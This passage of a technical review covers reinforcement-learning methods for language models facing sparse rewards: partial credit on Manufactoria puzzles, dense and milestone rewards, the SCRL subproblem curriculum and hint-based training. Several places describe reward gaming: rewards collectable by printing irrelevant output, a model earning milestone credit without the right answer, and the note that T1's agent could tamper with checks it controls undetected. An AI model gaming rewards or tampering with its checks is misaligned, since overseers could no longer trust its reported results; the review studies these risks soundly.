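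The main difference from the *h1* baselines may be how *R-HORIZON* selected its chains. Its training set included only chains with an expected accuracy above 25%, calculated by multiplying the model's pass rates on the individual problems. At a true pass rate of 25%, 99% of groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. The actual rate is usually lower than the calculated one, but still far from zero. If a model can already solve some of the long chains, it may not need a separate stage for each shorter length. This would also fit the success of the unordered mixture on star graphs.

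By default, the reward in these runs depended only on the last answer in the chain. Some runs also tested a stricter reward that required every intermediate answer to be correct, which makes successes rarer but avoids rewarding lucky guesses. With chains of two problems, the stricter reward raised the average score on chained problems from 36.5% to 40.2% and left the average on single problems almost unchanged.

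Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how the number of training updates needed grows with the depth of a proof. In their generated logic puzzles, the model must decide which of four statements follows from a list of facts and rules, and the depth D is the number of levels in the proof. The number of updates needed to reach 90% accuracy was proportional to D^γ. With rules that combine conditions by "and", the exponent γ was 1.33 for a curriculum, 1.70 for a uniform mixture and 2.36 for training only on the deepest puzzles. A fourfold increase in depth therefore takes about 6 times as many updates with the curriculum, 11 times as many with the mixture and 26 times as many with the deepest puzzles alone. The curriculum was the most efficient, but even training only on the deepest puzzles did not lead to exponential growth over the depths tested.

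This does not refute Motwani and colleagues' argument, because guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so the success rate never falls towards zero. But Ran-Milo and colleagues showed for their path-following task that guessing alone does not ensure learning. The logic puzzles may be easier to learn because each false statement has one randomly chosen flaw in its proof. A model that can check only part of a proof will sometimes find the flaw and rule that statement out, which improves its odds. In a chain of five word problems, by contrast, a model that solves four usually gets zero reward, the same as a model that solves none.

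## Manufactoria puzzles: partial credit and related puzzles as a first step

Partial credit changes what earns a reward while keeping the target problem, unlike smaller graphs, easier levels and shorter chains, which change the problems the model practises on. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested it on programming puzzles that their base model never solved in 128 attempts. They first gave credit for each test a program passed and then rewarded only full solutions. The model learned to solve nearly every puzzle this way, but neither reward worked alone. Practice on a related type of puzzle could replace the partial credit, but only if its solutions had a similar structure. Later studies found that partial credit helps much less when a model can earn it without getting closer to a solution.

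### A programming language with two kinds of instruction

Manufactoria is a browser game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language and wrote 14 families of puzzles for it, as part of a benchmark named DELTA. A tape is a string of colours such as BRRB, where B is blue and R is red. Some puzzles add yellow and green.

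A program consists of two kinds of node. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a node that depends on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end of the tape. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the END node and rejects one that has nowhere to go or loops forever. In a blog post, Sun and colleagues compare this to a Turing machine (the textbook model of a computer with a tape) that can read only at one end of the tape and write only at the other.

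In the HAS family, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence anywhere, such as BRRR. A correct program remembers how much of the sequence it has just seen:

| Matched so far | If the next colour is B | If the next colour is R |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | Nothing |
| B | B | BR |
| BR | B | BRR |
| BRR | B | Accept |

On the tape BRBRRR, the match grows to BR, falls back to B at the second blue and then grows to BRRR. The base model's sample program wrongly rejected the robot at the first unexpected colour, so it could accept only tapes that begin with BRRR. Its nodes also lacked the keyword that declares them as pullers.

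Sun and colleagues argue that these puzzles lie outside the pre-training data because players published solutions to the original game only as images, the text syntax is new, and the researchers designed the puzzle families themselves. They also argue that such a limited language demands unusual strategies, but this is less convincing for HAS. Tracking partial matches is a standard way to search text, and the base model's failed answer already described this approach, so the algorithm probably wasn't new to the model even though the language was.

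### Partial credit first, full solutions afterwards

The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with 4 billion weights. The HAS family had 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. If the model failed all 128 attempts on each test puzzle, it failed 12,800 times, which puts the 95% upper limit on its average pass rate at about one in 4,300. Each GRPO update used 16 rollouts on each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total, so even at that limit the model would produce a correct solution only about once every six updates.

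| Reward | Result on HAS |
|---|---|
| Full solutions only | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Rises for about 100 updates, then levels off with under 0.01% full solutions |
| Share of tests passed, then full solutions only | Under 1% full solutions for about 450 updates, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

Partial credit can start learning because wrong programs differ in how many tests they pass. If half of the test tapes lack the required sequence, a program that rejects every robot passes half of the tests. One that accepts only tapes beginning with BRRR passes a few more, and one that sometimes resumes its search after a mismatch passes more still. GRPO can reinforce the better programs even when none is correct. The step-level methods failed on the star graphs because every continuation scored zero, which left no such differences to reinforce.

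The same reward is poor at finishing the job. Imagine a group of 16 programs in which eight pass half of the tests, seven pass 90% and one passes all of them. The advantages under the two rewards are:

| Program | Share of tests passed | Full solutions only |
|---|---|---|
| Passes 50% (eight programs) | −0.99 | −0.26 |
| Passes 90% (seven programs) | +0.93 | −0.26 |
| Passes 100% (one program) | +1.42 | +3.87 |

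With partial credit, the seven flawed programs together receive more than four times as much reinforcement as the correct one. If training continues until all 16 programs pass the same 90% of the tests, every advantage is zero and learning stops. The full-solution reward gives nothing to nearly correct programs and strongly reinforces the rare correct one. But it only works if some programs are correct, and the partial-credit phase made these frequent enough.

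### The long plateau

Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise "grokking". The term originally described networks that memorise their training examples and only much later learn to solve new ones. Here the success rate was low on the training puzzles themselves, so the model had no memorised solutions to generalise from. The researchers describe the plateau as a period of exploration that ends when the model discovers the key strategy.

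Steady improvement could produce the same curve. Suppose a correct program requires ten decisions and the model gets each one right with probability q. The pass rate is then q¹⁰. When q rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, which looks flat on a chart, but when q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the pass rate goes from 11% to 35%. More successes also mean more reinforcement, so q itself may rise faster.

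The curve also resembles the plateau and rise that Huang and colleagues predict for mixtures of short and much longer chains, where practice on the short chains eventually makes the long ones learnable. The HAS puzzles include sequences of at least three to five colours, so practice on the shorter sequences could have helped the model learn the longer ones. Success rates for each sequence length would show whether the model learned the short ones first.

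Two additions shortened the plateau. One was experience replay, in which the training program stored correct answers and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. Each update used 48 of the 742 puzzles, so a given puzzle came up about every 15 updates. With replay, the rise came earlier but was slower, probably because the stored answers came from older versions of the model. Replay also can't help until the model has produced a correct answer to store.

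The other addition was feedback from the checker. When a program failed, the training setup showed the model the failed tests and let it continue its answer once. This also made the rise come earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution even after seeing why it failed.

The researchers saw the same plateau and rise with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different developer, and with the original model on the REGEX puzzles. When training continued after the original model had mastered the REGEX puzzles, its performance collapsed. A short partial-credit phase also made training on REGEX faster and steadier, although the base model could already solve some of those puzzles.

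### Two related families, one useful

Sun and colleagues also tried to teach the model to solve HAS puzzles without partial credit, by training it on other puzzle families first. They started with basic puzzles, such as accepting tapes that start with BR. They then trained one copy of the model on REGEX puzzles, in which the whole tape must match a pattern, such as one or more repetitions of RBR followed by an optional B. They trained another copy on COMPR puzzles, in which the tape, read as a binary number with blue as 1 and red as 0, must be at least some value, such as 13. Finally, they trained both copies on HAS.

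The copy trained on REGEX mastered HAS almost completely, while the success rate of the copy trained on COMPR stayed low. The two training sets were similar in size (560 and 535 puzzles), and both families belong to the benchmark's "easy" tier. The researchers conclude that a preparatory task has to be both easier than the target and similar to it in structure. REGEX and HAS both require the program to track its progress through a pattern, whereas COMPR requires it to judge the size of a number.

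This matches the star graph results, where only some of the smaller graphs helped. But the evidence comes from only one pair of families, and the difficulty ratings are the average scores of four other language models, which may not reflect what is hard for a model with 4 billion weights. If the model learned COMPR less well than REGEX, that could explain part of the difference. A fairer test would train both copies to the same success rate on their preparatory puzzles before training them on HAS.

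The researchers prefer partial credit as the more general method because it doesn't require anyone to find a suitable family of related puzzles. However, it needs tests that a partly correct program can pass.

### Where the warm-up was not enough

In the PREPEND family, the program must put a sequence such as BR at the beginning of the tape. With partial credit, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a full solution.

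This is difficult because painters write only at the end of the tape. One solution is to paint a yellow marker after the original tape, paint B and R, then move the original colours one by one from the front to the end. When the marker reaches the front, the program removes it and stops, leaving BR followed by the original tape. A program with only part of this procedure usually produces the wrong tape.

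A much simpler program just paints BR at the end. It gives the right result for an empty tape and for the tape BR, so it would earn some credit if the tests include such cases. Improving it means replacing the whole approach, and the first attempts at the new one could well score lower. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warm-up depends on the model's ability and the difficulty of the family. PREPEND belongs to the "medium" tier, where only GPT-5, of the four models tested in September 2025, had more than negligible success. None of the four solved the "hard" tier.

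A separate experiment tested how far learned programming skills carry over to new problems. The model had to write Python code that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon. Because the model could already solve some basic cases, Sun and colleagues rewarded only full solutions from the start. Success on the 6,000 training problems jumped to about 70% around update 200.

In these 2025 results, the model also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined features it had practised separately, such as a moving container and gravity. It solved fewer than 10% of the hardest versions tested, which had smaller containers and faster balls. Its success stayed near zero on scenes constructed so that the ball follows a perfectly repeating path. The researchers attribute this last failure to the need for a qualitatively new approach. However, a simulator that handled every collision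 correctly would also reproduce a repeating path, so errors that build up over many bounces could equally be the cause.

### Ordinary programming problems

On the HAS puzzles, switching from partial credit to full solutions made the difference between failure and mastery. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested both rewards on 3,521 ordinary programming problems and found no such benefit. After training with GRPO, their main model, which has 7 billion weights, had these success rates on new problems:

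| Reward | One attempt | At least one success in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Full solutions only | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| Share of tests passed | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| Share of tests for 256 updates, then full solutions for 512 | 40.6% | 57.8% |

Partial credit sped up early learning but did not raise the final result. Two other base models and a second training algorithm gave similar results or slightly favoured the full-solution reward. Partial credit also helped the main model solve few additional problems. The model solved 2,650 of the training problems under both rewards, failed 774 under both, and solved only 97 under one reward but not the other.

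A likely reason for the contrast with HAS is that one method solves all 742 HAS puzzles, so progress on any of them helps with the rest, while the programming problems call for many different algorithms. The model could also solve enough of the programming problems from the start for the full-solution reward to work without a warm-up.

Li and colleagues then examined 392 problems on which every program in the group had failed at least one test. For each problem, they obtained a correct program from a stronger model and found that, on average, one update with partial credit barely raised that program's probability. They had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failed programs into those that needed only small repairs and those with an unsuitable approach. In 57.4% of the groups, the update reinforced at least one unsuitable program while discouraging a repairable one.

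In one problem, the program must replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. A brute-force solution passed 84% of the tests and ran out of time on the rest. Another program was closer to the intended method but failed every test because of a logical error. Among the 318 problems whose groups contained both unsuitable and repairable programs, the best unsuitable program outscored the best repairable one 36.5% of the time. The classification relies on a language model's judgment, but the result suggests a plausible reason why partial credit can favor the wrong program.

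Some rewards are even easier to collect. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This can teach a weak model to write code that runs, but a program that prints one irrelevant word gets more than half of the full reward. Verma's graded reward for software repair had the same weakness because it gave credit for running commands and editing files.

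### Credit for a near match and for milestones

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared sparse and dense rewards on two deliberately narrow tasks. In one, the model had to produce a 68-character version of the film quotation that compares life to a box of chocolates. The dense reward used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another:

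reward = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quotation 0.48% of the time before training. Rewarding only exact matches raised this to 10.0%, and the edit-distance reward raised it to 48.8%. But a text with one wrong letter still earns about 0.985, so correcting the last mistake adds little reward. When Clay and colleagues started from a model they had already fine-tuned on the quotation, the edit-distance reward produced fewer exact matches than the exact-match reward.

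The other task was a single problem from the AIME 2025 contest, which asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. The pair (0, 0) appears in both lists, so the correct answer is 117.

A second language model acted as a process reward model, scoring the steps of a solution as well as its result. It checked for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the duplicate pair, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A correct final answer earned 1.0 regardless of the milestones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward and 92.2% after training with the dense reward.

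The milestones add up to only 0.6, which leaves a large gain for the correct answer. Clay and colleagues also made later milestones worth more, because equal credit could lead the model to stop after a few easy steps. They subtracted 0.3 for repeating the same reasoning and 0.5 for leaving out the final answer. These measures didn't always work. In one run, they started from a model they had trained to avoid the correct answer. It never answered 117, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, which is the credit for all five milestones and also the reward for answering 118.

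Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. But their successes started from pass rates of 0.48% and 3.9%. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and still never did after training with either reward. The HAS result is stronger evidence that partial credit can help a model with no observed successes. The contest experiment used the same problem for training and testing, with a reward designed around its known solution, so it doesn't show that the model got better at mathematics in general.

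### T1: one reward for every requirement met

Software tasks often come with separate checks for each requirement, which provide partial credit without a language model as judge. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, used such checks to train an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer's command line, such as finding the change that introduced a bug and repairing it. Their model, T1, has 122 billion weights, of which about 10 billion are active for each token. Its reward was

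reward = number of checks passed / 20

The training tasks had a median of four checks and a maximum of about 35. Yang and colleagues divided the number of passed checks by 20 for every task because they consider passing ten checks on a hard task to be more progress than passing two on an easy one. On this scale, passing ten out of 20 earns 0.5 and passing two out of four earns 0.1, whereas both would earn 0.5 if the score were the share of checks passed.

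This reward gives no bonus for finishing. On a task with four checks, each check adds 0.05, so a complete solution earns only 0.2. A second network partly compensates by predicting the reward from the unfinished attempt, so the model's actual reward is compared with the reward expected on that task. Yang and colleagues chose this older approach after a short trial with GRPO showed no improvement between updates 10 and 20.

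T1's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no partial credit, rose from 49.4% before reinforcement learning to 64.0% at update 110, in results from September 2026. The average training reward levelled off after about 50 updates, but the benchmark score kept rising after update 60, having reached at most about 57% by then. Partial credit also levelled off on HAS, but full solutions there remained almost absent until the reward changed. T1 already solved about half of the benchmark before this training, so it had many complete solutions to learn from.

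An earlier run that rewarded only full solutions reached 47.2%. It started from a weaker model, which scored 43.8%, and used different training tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not run a matched comparison.

The researchers guard against undeserved rewards mainly by choosing suitable tasks. A language model screened the tasks and rejected those with leaked tests, shortcuts or checks too weak to confirm that the work was done. The researchers also watched for attempts that kept getting longer to pass a few more checks, which had happened with a smaller model. T1's attempts grew from about 10 to 21 rounds of commands and then levelled off. But the checks run in an environment the agent controls, and nothing detects whether the agent has tampered with them.

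An agent can also pass new checks by breaking something that used to work. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) avoid rewarding this in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, where they train on changes to existing software. Their reward is the share of requested checks passed, but it drops to zero if any test of existing behaviour fails. An attempt that passes three of 12 checks without breaking anything therefore gets a higher reward (0.25) than one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing function (0).

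They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion weights, on 1,700 tasks from their employer, the data company Surge AI. About 700 of these were command-line tasks with no tests of existing behaviour, so the safeguard did not apply to them. In October 2026, the trained model solved 82.0% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 67.4% before training. On another benchmark, half of the original model's failed attempts passed at least 86% of the checks for the requested feature. Partial credit was therefore mostly helping a capable model finish nearly complete work, which is a much easier starting point than the HAS puzzles.

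## Turning the steps of a known solution into questions: SCRL

On the Manufactoria puzzles, a half-right program could earn partial credit by passing some of the tests, but a competition mathematics problem usually has only one checkable answer. Jiang and colleagues' method, Subproblem Curriculum Reinforcement Learning (SCRL), adds checks by turning the intermediate results of a known solution into questions that the model answers before the original problem. SCRL beat ordinary GRPO on all three models they tried. However, most of the improvement remained when only the final answer earned a reward, which suggests that the questions helped mainly as hints. Other methods give hints more directly, by showing the model the start of a solution, and critics doubt that a model trained this way learns to solve problems without hints.

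### One problem, four questions

In one of the paper's examples, a ball starts at a corner of an equilateral triangle and bounces off the sides. The problem is to count the launch directions that bring it to a corner for the first time after exactly 2,009 bounces. The usual trick is to reflect the triangle, instead of the ball's path, at each bounce. The path becomes a straight line through a grid of triangles and crosses a grid line at each bounce. A line to the corner *a* steps along one grid direction and *b* steps along another crosses 2(*a* + *b*) − 3 grid lines on the way.

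A language model received the problem, its answer and a reference solution, and wrote four questions. Shortened, with their answers, they are:

1. How many bounces occur before the ball reaches the corner given by a and b? (2(a + b) − 3)
2. This number must equal 2,009, so a + b = 1,006. How many pairs of non-negative whole numbers fit? (1,007)
3. If a and b share a factor greater than 1, the ball hits another corner too early. For how many of the 1,007 pairs does this happen? (505)
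4. What is the answer to the original problem? (502)

The instructions to the question writer require each question to be harder than the one before, to make sense on its own and to have a single checkable answer. The last question must be equivalent to the original problem. The model being trained sees all four questions at once and answers them in order in one rollout, putting each answer in its own marked block.

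Jiang and colleagues argue that this is better than giving hints, because the model has to derive the intermediate results itself. Their example only partly supports this. The second question contains the formula that answers the first, and the third mentions the 1,007 pairs that answer the second, so a model that reads ahead can copy both answers. In the sample rollout, the model explains the formula vaguely and does not derive it. Requiring each question to make sense on its own makes such leaks more likely, because a later question often has to restate an earlier result.

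### From four rewards to four advantages

Suppose four rollouts answer the four questions, and a program marks each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. With invented marks, the calculation looks like this:

| Rollout | Marks | After correction | Advantage, answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.58 | +1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |
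| C | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.73 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |

The correction counts only the correct answers before a rollout's first mistake. Rollout A fails the third question, so it loses credit for the fourth. SCRL then applies the GRPO formula to each column separately. For the third question, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the one success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ +1.73. Each advantage applies only to the tokens of the answer it was computed for, so Rollout B's first answer becomes more likely and its second less likely. Tokens outside the marked blocks have no effect, and neither does a rollout that ignores the required format.

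If only the final answer counted, every token in rollout A would receive +1.73, including those in its wrong third answer, and rollout C's three correct answers would receive −0.58. If rollout A had also got the last question wrong, only SCRL would have produced a training signal from the group.

With this correction, rollout A gets no credit for the original problem even though it solved it. Jiang and colleagues accept this drawback to avoid rewarding the model for late answers that do not follow from earlier ones. They acknowledge that an ambiguous or badly written question can block the credit for everything after it.

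Tests present only the original problem, and a model trained solely on lists of questions might come to depend on the lists. SCRL therefore shows the list to only half of the rollouts in each group. In a group of eight, four answer the list and four see the original problem alone, and averages are computed separately for each half. This leaves fewer attempts at the original problem. With a pass rate of 1%, four attempts include at least one success 3.9% of the time, compared with 7.7% for eight.

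### What keeps the signal from vanishing

Jiang and colleagues support the method with two theorems about the strength of the training signal. They measure this strength by calculating the average squared push that a rollout gives the weights in each possible direction, then taking the smallest of these averages. Their first theorem, the source of the "gradient dead zone", shows that the signal's strength is at most proportional to the success rate on the whole problem.

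According to the second theorem, the signal from the four-question version stays above a fixed positive value, however rarely the model solves the whole problem, as long as the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails each of the earlier questions. For example, if its success rates on those questions are all between 20% and 80%, a group of four rollouts has at least a 59% chance of being mixed on any one of the questions, and the guaranteed signal is proportional to that chance. The advantage over direct training therefore grows as the original problem gets harder. The proof uses only the first question, so one question of suitable difficulty is enough.

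The theorem also assumes that moving the weights in any direction noticeably changes the probabilities of both correct and incorrect answers. Real networks do not meet this condition. In a transformer, for example, scaling up one weight matrix and scaling down a matching one can leave every output unchanged. The gradient in that direction is zero, so the guarantee no longer holds, although the training signal may still be strong in other directions.

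More practically, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the updates the model receives for its answers to the earlier questions will help it solve the last one. A nonzero signal may not be useful, as in Verma's software-repair run.

### Results on three models

Jiang and colleagues trained three models on 1,024 hard competition problems for 300 updates. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions. Average accuracy over seven sets of mathematics problems was:

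| Model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | SCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.7% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.4% | 30.9% | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 31.1% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 38.3% |

The gain over GRPO is substantial only for the 4-billion-weight Qwen model. For Llama, SCRL is 0.2 points ahead of DAPO, but the table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, so this difference could be due to chance. SCRL also used more computation per update than GRPO because it generated more text. Early in training, its rollouts with the 4-billion-weight model averaged 1,752 tokens, compared with 1,161 for GRPO.

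The gains extended beyond mathematics. With the 14-billion-weight model, accuracy on GPQA, a set of science questions, was 41.4% after SCRL and 36.9% after GRPO. Accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, was 89.0% after SCRL and 84.2% after GRPO. The two methods were nearly equal on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming benchmark.

Jiang and colleagues also report that SCRL improves exploration on hard problems. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems, the 4-billion-weight model's pass@64 averaged 40.5% before training, 41.4% after SCRL and 36.8% after GRPO. Most of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from GRPO lowering pass@64, which SCRL avoided. Fine-tuning on solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2 raised pass@64 to 48.6%, although it gave lower accuracy than SCRL with a single attempt. These results do not show that SCRL taught the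 model to solve many problems it could not solve before.

### Most of the gain without credit for individual steps

To find out which parts of the method matter, Jiang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-weight model with several variants and averaged accuracy over five of the seven benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the 1,024 original problems | 40.3% |
| GRPO on 4,096 hard problems | 41.2% |
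| GRPO on the questions as 4,096 separate problems | 41.7% |
| Four questions per rollout, each scored, without the correction | 41.9% |
| Four questions per rollout, only the last one scored | 43.9% |
| Full SCRL | 44.2% |

SCRL gained 3.9 points over GRPO, and the variant that scored only the last question gained 3.6. This variant kept the lists of questions and the half-and-half prompts but gave each rollout a single reward, as GRPO does. Jiang and colleagues say this variant uses the questions only as hints, and they conclude from the remaining difference that step-level credit is effective.

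That difference is too small to support the conclusion. It depends on AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems, where full SCRL scored 16.5% and the variant 14.0%, a gap of less than one problem per attempt. On the other four benchmarks, the variant's average is slightly higher, at 51.4% compared with 51.1%.

Scoring every question without the correction worked less well than scoring only the last one. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that scoring every question this way can reward later answers after earlier ones fail, but scoring only the last question can do that too, and it did well. Another possible reason is that a single final reward reinforces early reasoning that leads to the right final answer. When each answer has its own advantage, the tokens of the first answer get no credit for helping with the fourth.

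A more informative comparison is training on the same questions one at a time, which gained only 1.4 points, so much of the benefit comes from having them together in one rollout. The average also rose with the number of questions, from 41.8% with only the last two to 42.8% with the last three. This trend fits the paper's explanation that more questions provide more intermediate rewards. It fits equally well with the questions working as hints, since longer lists reveal more of the route to the solution.

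### Showing part of a solution and taking it away

A simpler way to use a known solution is to put its first part in the prompt and have the model finish it. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, adjust the length of this part for each problem. For example, if the model's average reward is below a set threshold when it sees 60% of a solution, the training program next shows it between 60% and 100%. Otherwise, the program shows between 0% and 60%. The shown part shrinks as the model improves, and the program sometimes hides the whole solution so that the model also practises without help.

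They demonstrated the method on an artificial task with 16 input bits. For each input bit, the model writes a free bit of its choice and then a check bit. The check bit must be 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1: the input bit, the free bit and the previous check bit. Otherwise it must be 0. A model that guesses has a one in 65,536 chance of getting all 16 check bits right. If the model is given everything except the last step, it guesses correctly half the time, and once it has learned that step, it can move on to the last two steps.

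With 1,024 training examples, a 1-billion-weight Llama model learned the task in under 700 updates. Fine-tuning on the worked examples followed by ordinary reinforcement learning never earned more than the small reward for correct formatting. An earlier method called R3, which mixes starting points from all parts of the solution without adapting them, reached a reward of only 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 updates.

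The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. A fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion weights scored 12.5% on the DeepScaleR competition problems with adaptive hints and 9.1% without them. On GSM8K, it scored 70.7% with hints and 72.7% without. Amani and colleagues found no benefit when ordinary training already solved nearly all the training problems, which fits the idea that hints help mainly when successes are rare.

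In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) put the first half of a solution in the prompt as a hint for 100 updates, then the first quarter for 1,900. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, and the problems were among the hardest in a collection of 220,000. Tested without hints, a model with 1.5 billion weights, already trained for mathematical reasoning, improved from 61.8% to 72.5% on AIME 2024 and from 49.5% to 62.3% on AIME 2025. Keeping the hint at half the solution throughout training gave a lower average over five benchmarks, 60.3% compared with 63.3%.

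These gains are measured from the model's starting point, so they include the effect of 2,000 updates of reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues ran QuestA and GRPO for the same number of updates. QuestA beat GRPO by 0.3 points on the Llama model, 1.1 on the 4-billion-weight Qwen model and 0.4 on the 14-billion-weight one. These runs were much shorter than the original runs, which may have put QuestA at a disadvantage.

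In *POPE* (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used solutions written by people. They cut each solution at several evenly spaced points and kept the shortest opening from which the base model succeeded at least once. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without this opening. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, as in the Manufactoria experiments, and the main training set was 256 problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each.

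| Training data | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems, half with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easier problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| Hard, half with hints, and 1,000 easier problems | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

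The model took all these tests without hints. HMMT is a competition for high-school students. When the researchers retested the base model, it solved some of the problems it supposedly could not solve, and ordinary training made considerable progress on them. Training with hints helped most when the model had 16 attempts, so it seems to have made the model able to solve more of the problems.

The easier problems, by contrast, hindered learning on the hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of those that do not. Easier tasks made the hard ones learnable with star graphs and Blocksworld, but those easier tasks were smaller versions of the target, while the easier problems here were simply other mathematics problems. In a small experiment with one hard and one easy problem,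 an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a closely related one did.

The same human solutions were useful as starting points but worked poorly as text to imitate. After fine-tuning on the full solutions, the model solved 2.0% of the hard problems in one attempt, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Whether the model learns only to continue from hints

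Jiang and colleagues object that a model given part of a solution never has to discover that part, and so learns to continue from hints instead of solving the problem. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a problem containing x² − 5x + 6. A hint to try factoring suggests an approach the model could have found alone, whereas a hint that gives the factors, (x − 2)(x − 3), supplies the critical step.

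They measure how much a correct rollout depends on the hint by comparing its probability with and without it:

reliance = log π(rollout given the problem and hint) − log π(rollout given the problem)

If the average reliance over correct rollouts is R, they prove that

success rate without the hint ≥ success rate with the hint × e^(−R)

Suppose the model succeeds half the time with a hint and the average reliance is 2.3, which means correct rollouts are about ten times as likely with the hint as without it. The model must then already succeed at least 5% of the time without help. On the hardest problems, the model must rely heavily on any hint that works well. For example, if the unaided success rate is one in a million, any hint that raises it to one half has an average reliance of at least 13.

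However, the formula describes a model at one moment and doesn't predict the effect of training on hinted problems. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reuse your FLOPs* by training models only on problems that came with the start of a solution, then testing them on the same problems without it. Success on the unaided problems also rose. The models first improved when given openings about as long as those in training, then when given shorter ones. When training used only very long openings, the effect was slower but still measurable after 800 updates.

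The models did not just learn to repeat the solutions. On one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first nearly 90% of the model's continuations did too. During training, that share fell, and a different theorem that had appeared in under 2% of continuations became common. The same shift appeared when the model answered the problem without an opening. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to the model using the same weights in both settings, so a change learned in one also affects the other.

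Qu and colleagues found evidence for a more specific mechanism by which models learn from hints. Models often restate and recheck a hint's steps in their own words. The hint is part of the prompt, so training doesn't reinforce it, but the restated steps are part of the rollout, so a success makes the model more likely to produce them again. When the researchers instructed the model not to repeat anything from the hint, it solved more problems with hints and fewer without them.

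The strongest evidence for the objection comes from *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In this method, the model reads the reference solution to a problem it has failed, writes its own hints and tries again with them. With several hints per problem, accuracy without hints rose quickly at first and then declined. When hinted attempts kept the same weight throughout training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.0% on nine benchmarks, below the 47.6% from ordinary GRPO. Reducing that weight as unaided attempts began to succeed raised the average to 53.8%.

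Among problems that the model did not always solve, the program tracked the share on which every unaided attempt failed. It set the weight in proportion to the fifth power of that share, up to a maximum of 1. This made the reduction steep, since the fifth power becomes 32 times smaller when the share falls from 80% to 40%. The researchers also found that the updates from hinted and unaided attempts pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. This is weaker evidence, because two noisy updates to billions of parameters would be nearly perpendicular anyway.

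*ADHint* (2025) reports that when hinted and unaided rollouts share one average, the hinted ones receive most of the positive advantages because they succeed more often, and the model learns to imitate the hints. SCRL avoids this by giving each half of the group its own average.

These results suggest that skill transfers to the unaided problem, but that too much training with hints can undo the benefit. The successful methods either include unaided attempts throughout or reduce the hints over time. QuestA never trains without hints, and Li and colleagues found no further gain when they added a final stage without them. In the tests in *Teach to Learn*, QuestA again beat ordinary GRPO, by 0.6 to 1.5 points on three models. Including the runs by Jiang and colleagues, all six comparisons showed small gains.

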